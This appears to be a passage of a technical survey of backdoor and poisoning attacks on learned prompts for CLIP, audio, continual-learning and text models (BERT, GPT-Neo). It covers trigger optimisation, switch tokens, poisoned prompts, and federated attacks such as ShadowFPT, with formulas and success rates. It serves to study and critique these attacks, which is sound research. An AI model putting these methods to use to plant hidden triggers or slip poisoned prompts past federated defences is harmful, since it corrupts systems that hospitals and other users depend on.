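CLIP did not have this problem, even with the patch in the centre of the picture. This may be because the other three models are convolutional networks, whose early layers combine only nearby pixels, so a prompt at the edge has little influence on how they process a patch in the centre. The CLIP model tested was a transformer, in which attention can connect distant parts of a picture from the first layer. Huang and colleagues instead attribute CLIP's generally higher attack success rates to its greater capacity. Neither explanation has been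 tested directly.

With the patch in the centre, a bigger patch or more poisoned data had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR) for the ResNet-50. The ASR reached only about 33% with a patch of 8 by 8 pixels or a poisoning rate of 15%. Giving the backdoor loss more weight raised the ASR further, but clean accuracy fell substantially.

Huang and colleagues then optimised the colours of the central patch, updating the prompt twice for every update to the patch. They measured the ASR of each optimised patch with both prompts. These are the results for patches of 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10:

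| Backbone | Optimised patch, clean prompt | Optimised patch, poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.6% | 61.6% |
| Big Transfer | 27.4% | 96.4% |
| Instagram ResNeXt | 17.2% | 93.0% |
| CLIP | 10.0% | 99.9% |

Optimising the patch made it somewhat effective by itself against the three image classifiers, with an ASR up to about 17 points above the 10% expected from a useless patch, but not against CLIP. The poisoned prompt added between 35 and 90 points, so most of the ASR in this attack comes from the prompt. This may not hold for *BadCLIP*, because a patch that covers 1/64 of a picture gives the attacker far fewer values to adjust than noise that covers all of it.

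### SWARM: a token that switches the backdoor on

Testing a prompt with suspicious inputs can only find a backdoor that is active during the test. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a supplier who evades such tests by also running the finished system as a cloud service. The paper's attack, SWARM, puts the backdoor in one extra prompt token, which the supplier can add or remove at any time.

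SWARM attacks vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and turn each patch into a vector. The prompt is a set of 50 trainable vectors that the model processes together with the patch vectors. SWARM adds one more vector, called the switch, which has only 768 numbers in the main model. The system should classify every picture correctly when the switch is absent, even if the picture contains the trigger. Adding the switch should make the system give the target label to pictures that contain the trigger.

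Each training step has two stages. In the first, Yang and colleagues remove the switch and train the 50 ordinary vectors and the noise, using the correct labels for both clean and triggered pictures. In the second, they freeze the ordinary vectors, add the switch, and train the switch and the noise to produce the target label for triggered pictures and the correct label for clean ones. An additional loss penalises any change the switch makes to the model's internal features for clean pictures.

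The experiments covered 17 image tasks with 800 training pictures each. The averages were:

| | Clean pictures classified correctly | Pictures with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 61.5% | not reported |
| Switch off | 61.5% | 60.8% classified correctly |
| Switch on | 60.0% | 97.9% given the target label |

The attack success rate was above 95% on every task. However, the trigger sometimes lowered accuracy even with the switch off. On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 62.6%, which a careful customer who already had the trigger might notice.

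The attack needs a separate switch to work well. When Yang and colleagues trained a single set of vectors for both purposes, the attack success rate fell to between 66% and 70% on the three datasets they tried. Without a switch, training pushes the same vectors toward two different answers for the same picture.

Optimising the noise also helped, partly by protecting clean accuracy. With random noise as the trigger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of objects, the ASR was 86.7%, but the system classified only 28.2% of clean pictures correctly when the switch was on. With optimised noise, the ASR was 97.0% and clean accuracy was 76.4%. Learning to respond to random noise, which the backbone barely reacts to, seems to have disrupted the features of ordinary pictures.

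Yang and colleagues also report two partial success rates, P-ASR (14.4%) and I-ASR (11.9%). These appear to measure how often the system gives the target label with only the switch and with only the trigger, respectively. If so, the backdoor needs both parts. Training adjusted both the ordinary vectors and the noise so that the noise would be harmless while the switch was off. The same noise might have a larger effect on a prompt without this training, so the 11.9% is not a baseline for an unmodified model.

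### BAPLe: do few parameters protect medical models?

Prompt learning is attractive to hospitals because they often have few labelled scans. In *BAPLe*, Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) asked whether having so little data and so few trainable parameters also makes a backdoor harder to plant. Their attack trains shared context vectors, as CoOp does, together with noise that changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. It also puts a small visible patch, such as a logo, in the bottom left corner of the image.

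Hanif and colleagues attacked four medical versions of CLIP, each on three datasets of chest X-rays or tissue slides, with 32 pictures per class. Training changed about 0.1% of the parameters. They give the poisoning rate as 5%, but in their example for Kather, a tissue dataset with nine classes, 8 of the 288 pictures (2.8%) are poisoned.

For comparison, Hanif and colleagues ran older attacks on both the prompt and the whole model. The table shows backdoor accuracy on the three X-ray datasets for BAPLe and for BadNets, an older attack that uses a fixed patch. They average backdoor accuracy over every choice of target class, and the measure again includes pictures of the target class.

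| Model and dataset | Fixed patch, whole model trained | Fixed patch, prompt trained | BAPLe, prompt trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 57.4% | 51.0% | 99.4% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 52.1% | 37.3% | 96.5% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 76.5% | 28.4% | 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 62.7% | 97.5% | 100% |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 83.0% | 94.2% | 99.8% |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 94.5% | 100% | 99.6% |

With the fixed patch, training only the prompt seemed to protect MedCLIP but made BioMedCLIP more vulnerable. The type of trigger also mattered, since WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, was less effective in all six cases when only the prompt was trained than when the whole model was. Having few trainable parameters therefore did not reliably make a model either safer or more vulnerable.

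The low figures for MedCLIP may mean that the fixed patch had almost no effect. If a trigger has no effect, the shares of pictures that a system assigns to each class still add up to 100%, so its backdoor accuracy, averaged over every choice of target, is 50% with two classes and 33% with three. Scores of 51.0% or 37.3% could be close to these baselines.

BAPLe raised these scores to at least 96.5%, so optimising the trigger helped a lot on MedCLIP. On BioMedCLIP, a fixed patch was already enough. This is consistent with the limit on prompts with shared context vectors. BioMedCLIP's image encoder probably responded to the patch more strongly than MedCLIP's did, while optimised noise can affect either encoder.

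The comparison does not show how much the prompt adds to BAPLe's result. In their main results, Hanif and colleagues report the clean accuracy of unpoisoned prompts but not the backdoor accuracy, so there is no baseline for the trigger's effect without poisoning. Those results also do not include an attack that optimises the noise while training the whole model. They therefore show that BAPLe can poison a prompt, but not that a prompt is easier to poison than a full model.

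Clean accuracy was usually at most about 2 points below an unpoisoned prompt's accuracy, and sometimes above it. The exception was MedCLIP on MIMIC, where it fell from 58.5% to 47.2%. A hospital with a reliable test set would probably notice a drop that large.

Khan, Nawaz and colleagues later moved the noise and the prompt, unchanged, from one medical model to another. The backdoors sometimes survived, depending on the dataset and on which model the supplier had used for training. Because both were moved together, a successful attack on the new model could again be due to the noise alone. Testing the noise with a clean prompt on the new model would separate the noise's effect from the prompt's.

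### Audio-language models

*TrojanWave* (2025) extends this kind of attack to audio-language models, which match recordings with written descriptions much as CLIP matches pictures with captions. The supplier keeps the model fixed, trains the prompt on a few examples per class, and places faint triggers in both the sound wave and its frequency spectrum. The experiments covered 11 audio classification datasets.

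As with images, an attacker can slightly change every value in an audio recording. Five seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second contain 80,000 values. Optimised noise can also fool unmodified audio models, so the attack success rate for a poisoned audio prompt needs a trigger-only baseline, as it does for an image prompt.

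## Attacks that change only the training data

An attacker who supplies only data has to rely on the victim's own training run to plant a backdoor. Few studies have tried this on learned prompts. The most direct test is on image classifiers that learn new classes in stages.

### One supplier among many

In *Attack On Prompt*, Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2024) study continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks and loses access to each task's data after learning it. Every task adds new classes, and a different supplier provides the pictures for each class. The mapping agency might train its model on forests and rivers first and factories and highways later, buying the photographs of each kind of land from a different firm. The firm that sells the forest photographs wants the model to label every photograph with its trigger as "forest", including photographs of kinds of land the agency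 has not yet added.

The attacked methods use a pool of soft prompts. In L2P, the first method of this type, each prompt has a key, which is another trainable vector. The fixed backbone, a vision transformer, first processes a picture without prompts to get a feature vector. L2P then picks the few prompts whose keys are most similar to that vector, and the backbone processes the picture again with those prompts added.

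Training changes the prompts, the keys and a final classifier, but not the backbone. This is much closer to ordinary prompt learning than fine-tuning the whole model is, but the classifier can have far more trained weights than a typical prompt. With 200 classes and feature vectors of length 768, it has 153,600 weights, almost 19 times as many as CoOp's default prompt.

The attacker controls the pictures of one class. They can alter at most 25 of them, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255, and they cannot change labels. They do not see the other suppliers' pictures, the victim's training settings or the number of tasks to come. Nguyen and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but the attacker knows that the victim uses a pool of prompts. In the experiments, the attacker also prepared the trigger on the same pretrained backbone that five of the six victims used.

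In tests of the finished system, the experiments tripled the trigger's strength, changing each colour value by up to 48 steps. BadCLIP limited changes to 4 steps, so this trigger would be much easier to see.

The 25 altered pictures make up 0.1% of ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, paintings and other renditions of 200 kinds of object, and 0.5% of CUB200, which has photographs of 200 bird species. Those percentages imply an average of about 125 pictures per class in ImageNet-R and 25 in CUB200, so the altered pictures are a much larger share of what the attacker supplied, roughly a fifth for ImageNet-R and nearly all for CUB200.

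### Preparing a trigger that lasts

The attacker cannot compute gradients through the victim's training, so they train a stand-in for the victim's system. They split a public dataset, usually Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of 200 kinds of object), into two parts and train a pool of prompts on the first part together with their own clean pictures. In this static stage, the stand-in learns to recognise the attacker's class among others. The attacker then keeps the prompts P fixed and uses gradient descent to find a trigger δ that solves

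$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{x\in D_m}L(x+\delta,\,c_m;\,P)$$

where D_m contains the attacker's own pictures and c_m is their correct class. Every picture in the sum already belongs to the target class, so the trigger becomes a pattern that makes a forest photograph look even more like forest to the stand-in. When the victim trains on pictures with this pattern, training can strengthen the link between the pattern and the class.

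A trigger tuned to one fixed set of prompts may stop working as the prompts change. Each new task trains the prompts further on clean images, which can overwrite what they learned from earlier tasks. The dynamic stage imitates this process. The attacker trains the stand-in on the second part of the public data, then alternates between 20 rounds of improving the trigger and one epoch of training the prompts on clean data. Nguyen and colleagues repeated this cycle 10 times for ImageNet-R and 5 times for CUB200. The cycle has much the same purpose as the retraining step in *Sleeper Agent*.

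Narcissus, an earlier attack, also optimises a trigger on pictures of the target class but uses a fixed stand-in. It worked well on the first task but less well on later ones. On CUB200, with Tiny ImageNet as the public data, its average attack success rate (ASR) was about 14% against L2P and 43% against DualPrompt, a related method, while the new attack's was over 99.9% against both. The two attacks also used different losses, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the dynamic stage. Adding more dynamic rounds did not consistently raise the ASR.

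### What the sigmoid loss does

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that their first triggers fooled clean systems too. They blamed the softmax with cross-entropy, which compares the target's score with the scores of all the other classes and so keeps pushing the target further ahead. The dynamic stage therefore uses a sigmoid loss, also called binary cross-entropy, which treats each class separately. If s_j is the score of class j, the gradient is

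$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=\sigma(s_j)-[j=c_m],\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Suppose the target and one rival class both have a score of 4 and all other classes are far behind. The softmax gives the target a probability of 50%, so the gradient on its score is −0.5 and training keeps raising it. With the sigmoid, σ(4) is 0.982, so the gradient is −0.018 and the target's score hardly moves. The sigmoid loss therefore limits how far training raises the target's score, but some competition between classes remains because the loss still lowers the rival's score, which has a gradient of 0.982.

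The results show how much this matters. Nguyen and colleagues added both kinds of trigger to pictures and gave them to systems that had trained only on clean data. The table shows how often these systems gave the target label:

| Clean system on ImageNet-R | Trigger from cross-entropy | Trigger from sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| L2P, 5 tasks | 34.2% | 0.0% |
| L2P, 10 tasks | 74.2% | 0.0% |
| DualPrompt, 10 tasks | 42.9% | 0.0% |
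| DualPrompt, 20 tasks | 96.9% | 0.0% |

This is the trigger-only baseline that *BadCLIP* lacks. With the sigmoid trigger, nearly all of the ASR must come from the altered training pictures.

### Results on six prompt-based learners

The attack worked against all six methods, and clean accuracy never fell by more than about 1 point. These are the ASRs after 25 altered pictures, with the target class in the first task and Tiny ImageNet as the attacker's public data:

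| Victim's method | ImageNet-R, 5 tasks | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | ImageNet-R, 20 tasks | CUB200, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 99.96% |
| L2P-PGP | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 99.97% |
| DualPrompt | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.2% | 99.93% |
| DualPrompt-PGP | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.0% | 99.93% |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% | not reported |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2% | 96.6% | 71.3% | not reported |

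The attack success rate (ASR) against HiDe-Prompt was at least 93.8%, even though HiDe-Prompt's backbone had different pretraining from the attacker's stand-in. An exact copy of the victim's backbone therefore helps the attacker less than one might expect. Using CIFAR-100 instead of Tiny ImageNet as the public data made almost no difference on CUB200.

CODA-Prompt mixes all the prompts in its pool with different weights instead of selecting a few. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the clean prompts therefore always have some influence on pictures with the trigger. This cannot fully explain the low figure, because CODA-Prompt was almost as vulnerable as the others with 5 or 10 tasks. The figure is low only after 20 tasks, when there has been more clean training to erase the backdoor.

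On ImageNet-R with 10 tasks, altering five pictures, or 0.02% of the data, gave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 92% on L2P and 91% on L2P-PGP. PPT needed a much larger share on SST-2, but the tasks and triggers differ too much for a fair comparison.

The experiments show that data prepared with gradients from a stand-in model can plant a backdoor in a system whose backbone never changes. It is less clear how much of the backdoor is in the prompts. On DualPrompt-PGP, pictures with the trigger were most similar to the key of one prompt that clean pictures hardly matched, so the choice of prompt seems to be part of the mechanism. But the classifier trains on the same poisoned pictures and may contain an important part of the backdoor. A defence that reset the classifier and retrained the system on stored clean pictures reduced the ASR to zero, while ordinary retraining on 1,200 stored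 pictures left it at 97% or more. An attack on CoOp would have to work without a poisoned classifier, because CoOp doesn't train one.

### Wording as a trigger in ProAttack

For text, the best-known attacks with correct labels use written prompts. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* introduces ProAttack, which adds a short phrase or question about the task to every training sentence, such as a question about its sentiment. The attacker uses one wording for some sentences of the target class and a different wording for all other sentences. Every label is correct and no strange words appear, but the first wording occurs only with the target label, so the model learns to give that label whenever that wording is present.

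The victim fine-tunes the whole language model but does not train the prompt, which is ordinary text. These results therefore do not show whether the same data could steer a small trainable prompt.

With full datasets, the researchers poisoned 1,000 of the 6,920 training sentences in SST-2, 1,000 of the 11,915 posts in OLID (a dataset of offensive language) and 9,000 of the 128,000 articles in AG's News. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 99.0% and 100% on both sizes of BERT, and clean accuracy stayed within 1 point of a clean model's. NTU Singapore's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* describes a later experiment on radiology reports, in which a poisoned model wrongly answered that no treatment was needed in 78% to 81% of cases with the trigger wording.

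The few-shot experiments used 16 examples per class, or 24 for OLID. On SST-2, which then had 32 training sentences, the number of poisoned sentences mattered a great deal:

| Poisoned sentences | BERT-large: ASR | BERT-large: clean accuracy | GPT-Neo: ASR | GPT-Neo: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.8% | 88.3% | 52.2% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 41.1% | 81.9% | 84.5% | 75.0% |
| 6 | 84.2% | 84.0% | 96.2% | 75.6% |
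| 8 | 96.5% | 81.1% | 95.9% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 80.4% | 99.9% | 76.1% |

Eight sentences make up half of the target class, which has only 16. Without poisoning, BERT-large scored 88.1% and GPT-Neo scored 82.9%, so the stronger attacks also lowered accuracy by at least 7 points. The effect on XLNet, another language model, was worse. With ten poisoned sentences, its attack success rate was 100% but its clean accuracy was 53.7%, so it may have given most sentences the target label.

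The main few-shot results show ASRs from 83.5% to 100% across five datasets and four models. These are best cases, because the researchers chose the number of poisoned examples separately for each combination of dataset and model. The paper also claims that six poisoned examples gave GPT-Neo an ASR above 95% on four datasets, including the film reviews of MR, but its table lists 63.8% for MR. The claim does fit COLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so the paper may have written MR by mistake.

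An attacker who supplies only data can use ProAttack if the victim takes the wording of its prompts from that data. Shuai Zhao, the first author, argues in Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* that this is realistic because people often adopt shared prompt templates. The same article reports that the attack success rate fell substantially when the researchers later trained only a few parameters, including by prompt tuning. The near-perfect success rates for whole models are therefore a poor guide to how well ProAttack would work on a small learned prompt.

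### Choosing examples that need the trigger

Another weakness of ProAttack is that wordings similar to the trigger also activate the backdoor. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested a poisoned BERT on SST-2 with the real trigger and four ordinary variations of it. The real trigger had an ASR of 99.8%, and the variations had ASRs between 77.5% and 99.0%. On a clean model, all five had ASRs between 6% and 11%. A user who phrased the task in one of these ways would get the target label for most sentences and soon suspect the model.

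An attacker can prevent this by adding pieces of the trigger to clean examples from every class, so that only the complete trigger predicts the label. But this made ProAttack much weaker, and its ASR fell to about 20% when the attacker poisoned 2% of the data or less. This is the usual difficulty with correct labels, because the model can already predict them from the text without the trigger.

The method of Xie and colleagues, Contrastive Shortcut Injection, deals with this by choosing sentences whose words explain their labels badly. The attacker trains a clean model and computes a score for every sentence x in the target class:

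$$\Delta L(x)=L_{\text{target}}(x)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq\text{target}}L_c(x)$$

L_c is the model's raw score for class c before the softmax, and K is the number of classes. The attacker poisons the sentences with the lowest values.

Suppose the target is "positive" and an enthusiastic review has a score difference of 3. The model gives the correct label a probability of 95%, so the error that drives training is only 0.05. A lukewarm positive review with a difference of 0.2 gets a probability of 55% and an error of 0.45. If the trigger is added to the lukewarm review, training has about nine times as much error to reduce, and relying on the trigger is an easy way to reduce it. *Sleeper Agent* similarly poisoned the images with the largest gradients.

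The second part of the method designs the trigger. A large language model proposes wordings, and the attacker scores them by how strongly they make a model favour the target label. A search then generates variations of the highest-scoring wordings. This part uses scores, not gradients. The victim again fine-tunes the whole model.

With 10% poisoning, the attack had an ASR of 100% on SST-2, IMDb and OLID, for both BERT and the smaller DistilBERT. Similar wordings gave the target label in 7.6% to 16.7% of cases, compared with 66% to 98% for ProAttack. On SST-2, the ASR was still 85% with 1% poisoning and 74% with 0.5%. If the attack used the same training set as ProAttack, it poisoned at most about 70 and 35 sentences at these rates.

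Xie and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, with full and few-shot data. "False triggers" is the share of inputs with a similar wording that got the target label:

| Attack | Full data: ASR | Full data: false triggers | Few-shot: ASR | Few-shot: false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten trigger | 97.8% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 91.2% |
| With pieces of the trigger in clean examples | 30.7% | 23.5% | 40.4% | 17.2% |
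| The same, with chosen sentences | 77.3% | 22.5% | 53.3% | 22.3% |
| The same, with a designed trigger | 55.8% | 19.2% | 85.5% | 14.2% |
| Full method | 100% | 13.9% | 100% | 12.0% |

The paper's table marks the fourth row as using chosen sentences and a designed trigger, without pieces of the trigger in clean examples. That does not fit the paper's explanation of the results, which this report follows instead. On this reading, choosing sentences helps more with full data, where there are many to choose from, and designing the trigger helps more in the few-shot case, where there are hardly any.

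### Poisoning a CLIP prompt without a trigger

*Witches' Brew* used gradient alignment to change how an ordinary image network classified one unmodified picture. A firm might want to do the same to the agency's prompt, so that the model classifies one photograph of a factory as forest. This attack, with correctly labelled pictures and no trigger, would be the most direct test of gradient alignment on a learned prompt. A short literature search found no study that tried it on CLIP prompt tuning, and so no measured success rate.

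The experiments closest to prompt learning train a new classifier on top of a pretrained network. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), the attacker uses feature collision, which alters a correctly labelled picture until its features in the network are close to the target picture's. When the victim trained every layer, the attack needed about 50 poisoned pictures to work reliably. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes feature collision as effective only when the victim starts from a pretrained network, because training from scratch produces different features. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) considers gradient alignment in the same pretrained setting and assumes that the attacker knows the network, the training data and the training procedure.

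In CoOp, a photograph affects the prompt only through its label and its image feature. So if feature collision gave a forest photograph exactly the same image feature as the factory photograph, training on it with the label "forest" would produce the same gradient as training on the factory photograph with that wrong label. The two gradients would align perfectly at every training step, not just for the prompt the attacker used to prepare the poison.

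Even with perfect alignment, the attack could fail, because the poisoned photograph would act like a single label error, which CoOp's shared context resists fairly well. CLIP would also probably classify the altered photograph as a factory, so its label would conflict with CLIP's prediction even though a human viewer would consider it correct. Robust losses such as GCE and MAE would then reduce the photograph's influence. An attacker might get around this with a partial collision or several altered photographs, but how well that works would need to be tested.

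### Images altered to make prompt learning fail

Researchers have also tested prompts against unlearnable examples, which are pictures with faint noise that stops a model from learning anything useful from them. People often add this noise to protect their own pictures from unauthorised training, but a hostile supplier could use it to lower a victim's accuracy. The method does not create a backdoor or make the model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

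One common type, error-minimising noise, makes the correct label too easy to predict. If the noise on a forest photograph raises the probability of "forest" from 60% to 99%, the error term in the training gradient falls from 0.40 to 0.01, so the photograph barely changes the model. The model learns to recognise the noise instead of the trees and does badly on photographs without it.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A3*, note that earlier methods assume the victim trains from scratch or uses many altered pictures. They tested few-shot prompt learning instead. With error-minimising noise on the training pictures, CoCoOp's harmonic mean accuracy averaged 65.5% over seven datasets. Their own training method, which aligns image and text features using adversarial changes, reached 82.4% on the same kind of data.

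The effect of the noise on CoCoOp is the gap between its low score and its accuracy on clean pictures. As a rough guide, its results over 11 datasets in the *BadCLIP* experiments give a harmonic mean of about 76%, which would suggest a drop of around 10 points. The seven datasets may be easier, which would make the drop larger. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) also examines how vulnerable unlearnable examples are to pretraining. A pretrained encoder can recognise many objects before it processes any altered picture, so the noise has to compete with features that training cannot change.

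## Malicious participants in federated prompt learning

Federated prompt learning lets hospitals, companies or regional offices train a prompt together without sharing their data, but any of the participants (clients) could be malicious. A malicious client fully controls its own training run, as a prompt supplier does, but contributes only part of the final prompt.

### One round of training

Suppose 20 regional offices of the mapping agency each have private photographs. At the start of each round, the server sends every office the current global prompt. Each office tunes its copy on its own photographs, leaves the backbone unchanged and sends the tuned prompt back. The server averages the 20 prompts number by number and uses the average as the global prompt for the next round.

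Zhao, Du and colleagues (2022), in *FedPrompt*, applied this method to language models. If client k has n_k training examples and returns the prompt P^k, the new global prompt is

$$P_{\text{new}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,P^{k}$$

where K is the number of clients and N is the total number of examples. For BERT, each client sent about 16,000 numbers per round instead of 110 million. Accuracy on the film reviews of SST-2 was 90.2%, compared with 91.0% when the clients trained the whole model.

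The formula gives more weight to clients with more data, but the server cannot verify how many examples each client has because the data is private. If 19 honest clients have 100 examples each and a malicious one claims to have 1,900, the malicious client's prompt gets half the total weight. A server can prevent this by weighting all clients equally, as in the examples below.

### How averaging weakens one client in 20

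Suppose the attacker adds a trigger to a factory photograph. With the honest prompt, CLIP gives the photograph a similarity of 0.30 to "factory" and 0.20 to "forest". The malicious client trains its own copy of the prompt until "forest" leads by 0.02, which changes the gap between the two classes by 0.12. If the other 19 prompts leave the gap unchanged, averaging all 20 changes the gap by only about 0.12 / 20 = 0.006, and "factory" still leads by 0.094. This assumes that similarities change in proportion to changes in the prompt, which is only roughly true.

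The client could send a prompt 20 times as far from the global one. This would move the average to where the attacker wanted it, but the upload would be easy to spot. The attacker could also control more clients. Controlling five out of 20 would change the gap by 0.03.

Another option is to repeat the attack every round. Write b for the share of the intended change that the global prompt already contains, and h for the share of it that survives the honest clients' training. If the malicious client always returns the full change, then

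$$b_{\text{new}}=0.05+0.95\,h\,b$$

If honest training does not alter the change, h is 1 and the global prompt contains 64% of the change after 20 rounds. If honest training erases half of the change each round, the global prompt never contains more than 10% of it. Honest clients have no photographs with the trigger, so their training does not directly target the backdoor, but it can overwrite it by accident.

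The attacker can also use a better trigger. If the trigger by itself raises the similarity to "forest" from 0.20 to 0.296, "factory" leads by only 0.004, so the diluted change of 0.006 is enough to make "forest" the answer.

### A fixed trigger word

Zhao and colleagues tested the weakest version of the attack. They poisoned the training data of one client in ten with a trigger word and false labels, but the client otherwise trained and uploaded its prompt normally. After one round of local training, the client's own prompt had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, but the ASR of the global prompt stayed low for all 20 rounds. With BERT on SST-2, the global ASR was 13.3%, compared with 12.4% without an attack. Across all 48 combinations of dataset, model and data split, the attack never raised the global ASR by more than 6 percentage points.

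PPT used the same three language models and about the same share of poisoned data in ordinary training, and its ASR was at least 99.2%, so the difference seems to come from the averaging. If one client in ten were malicious and honest training erased none of its changes, the global prompt would contain 88% of the intended change after 20 rounds. Honest training probably overwrote much of the backdoor, although a prompt containing most of the change might also have a low ASR.

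A fixed, meaningless word does little to an unpoisoned model, so the prompt must contain almost the whole backdoor. Zhao and colleagues conclude that federated prompt tuning is robust to "normal" backdoor attacks, but they warn that special methods might still work. Their attacker used only one of the tricks above, repetition.

### Noise trained together with the prompt

Attacks on CLIP prompts have been more successful, partly because the attacker can optimise the trigger. Khan and colleagues' attack follows the method of *BadCLIP*, with 25% of clients malicious. Each malicious client has its own trigger, faint noise that changes each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

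*BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) allows changes of up to 8 steps and lets the malicious clients cooperate. After each round, these clients average their triggers among themselves, without ever sending them to the server, so that they all train the prompt to respond to the same noise.

The main results of the two papers overlap on four datasets. These results are for CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder and plain averaging, and the BadPromptFL figures are for data split evenly between clients:

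| Dataset | SABRE-FL's attack: clean accuracy | SABRE-FL's attack: backdoor accuracy | BadPromptFL: clean accuracy | BadPromptFL: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 77.9% | 41.7% | 97.1% | 83.5% |
| Pets | 94.2% | 16.3% | 93.0% | 63.3% |
| Textures | 65.6% | 34.8% | 73.1% | 67.4% |
| Aircraft | 32.8% | 93.9% | 43.3% | 85.5% |

Stronger noise explains only part of the difference. When Khan and colleagues doubled the strength of their noise, backdoor accuracy rose to 51.4% on textures but fell to 6.0% on pets. Sharing the trigger probably helps, because clients with separate triggers each train the prompt to respond to a different pattern, and averaging weakens the response to every pattern. BadPromptFL also trained for 100 rounds. Neither paper tested these factors separately.

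Attacks also tend to succeed more often when a larger share of clients is malicious. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, backdoor accuracy exceeded 80% on most datasets when at least half the clients were malicious. Zhang and colleagues tried shares from 10% to 40% and found that the ASR usually approached 100% when the share exceeded 20%. They don't state the share they used for their main results, which makes the table harder to interpret.

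Some datasets are easier to attack than others. Aircraft models look alike, and CLIP often confuses them even without a trigger, so a small change in similarity can change the prediction. CLIP separates pet breeds much better. But how well CLIP separates the classes cannot be the whole explanation, since BadPromptFL had an attack success rate of 83.5% on flowers despite a clean accuracy of 97.1%.

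BadPromptFL's reported ASR of above 90% holds for only some datasets. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, the attack exceeded 90% on three of eight datasets when clients had similar data and on five when each client had different classes. With a ResNet-50 encoder and different classes for each client, it reached only 31.9% on the pets dataset. Zhang and colleagues describe the ASR of an untuned model as zero, but their tables don't report a measurement of it. Neither paper includes a trigger-only baseline, so neither shows how much of its result comes from the poisoned prompt.

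### ShadowFPT: training the trigger first

*ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that one malicious client among 20 can be enough for a backdoor attack. The trigger is a 32 by 32 pixel patch in the bottom right corner, covering about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. Before federated training starts, the malicious client trains this patch against CLIP's fixed image encoder, using handwritten class descriptions instead of a learned prompt.

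Write x_δ for a picture x with the patch δ. Averaged over the training pictures, the patch minimises

$$L(\delta)=\big(1-\cos(f(x_\delta),z)\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m}\big(1-\cos(h_l(x_\delta),\mu_l)\big)$$

The first term makes the final image feature f similar to the text feature z of the target class. In the second term, h_l is the image's feature at one of m chosen layers inside the image encoder, and μ_l is the average feature of real target-class images at that layer. If the target is "forest", the patch should make a photograph of a factory resemble a forest both at the chosen layers and in the encoder's final output.

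In every round of federated training, the client then does the following:

1. It receives the global prompt and uses it to compute an up-to-date text feature for the target class.
2. It adjusts the patch to match this feature while keeping the prompt fixed.
3. It fixes the patch and trains its copy of the prompt on clean pictures with correct labels and on patched pictures with the target label.
4. It uploads the prompt and keeps the patch secret.

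The patch already moves pictures most of the way to the target class, so the prompt needs only a small change. To check how well this hides the attack, Zhai and colleagues reduced the clients' prompts to two dimensions and plotted them. Earlier attacks produced clear outliers, whereas the ShadowFPT prompt was close to the average of the honest ones. A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in a prompt, so a filter that uses the full prompts might still separate the malicious one from the rest.

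The attacker has to know the backbone, which is realistic for CLIP, and needs pictures of the target class. In these experiments, each client had five classes and no two clients shared a class, so the malicious client was apparently the only one with pictures of the target class. Targeting "forest" might be harder if all 20 offices were training the prompt on their own forest photographs.

### How large is the improvement?

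For text prompts on Caltech101, a dataset of general objects, ShadowFPT had an average ASR of 90.36%, compared with 19.81% for the best earlier attack. These averages cover nine ways of combining the clients' prompts, eight of which include some defence. With plain averaging, which has no defence, ShadowFPT reached 92.41% and the best earlier attack, A3FL, reached 64.58%. Most of the 70-point gap in the averages therefore comes from ShadowFPT's ability to get past defences.

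The 90.36% version trains the patch on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. A version that uses only the malicious client's own pictures averaged 84.28%, so the attacker doesn't need much outside data.

The comparison also omits the two most relevant attacks, BadPromptFL and the attack by Khan and colleagues, which were both designed for federated prompts. Zhai and colleagues tested eight earlier attacks, including general backdoor attacks and attacks on federated training of whole models. It is therefore unclear how much ShadowFPT improves on the best existing attack on prompts.

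The attack also worked on images of flowers and on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, and with prompts in the image encoder or in both encoders. Its average ASR was at least 90% in all nine combinations of dataset and prompt location. In eight of them, clean accuracy was at most 2.3 points below that of the strongest earlier attack. For text prompts on flowers, it was 5.8 points below. Zhai and colleagues compare accuracy only between attacks, not with training where every client is honest, so the attack's full effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

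### Where the weakness lies

The ablation on Caltech101 separates the patch from the poisoned prompt better than most studies of image prompts do. It gives these average ASRs over the nine ways of combining prompts:

| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random patch | 21.32% |
| Trained patch, no poisoned prompt | 49.75% |
| Trained patch and poisoned prompt | 90.36% |

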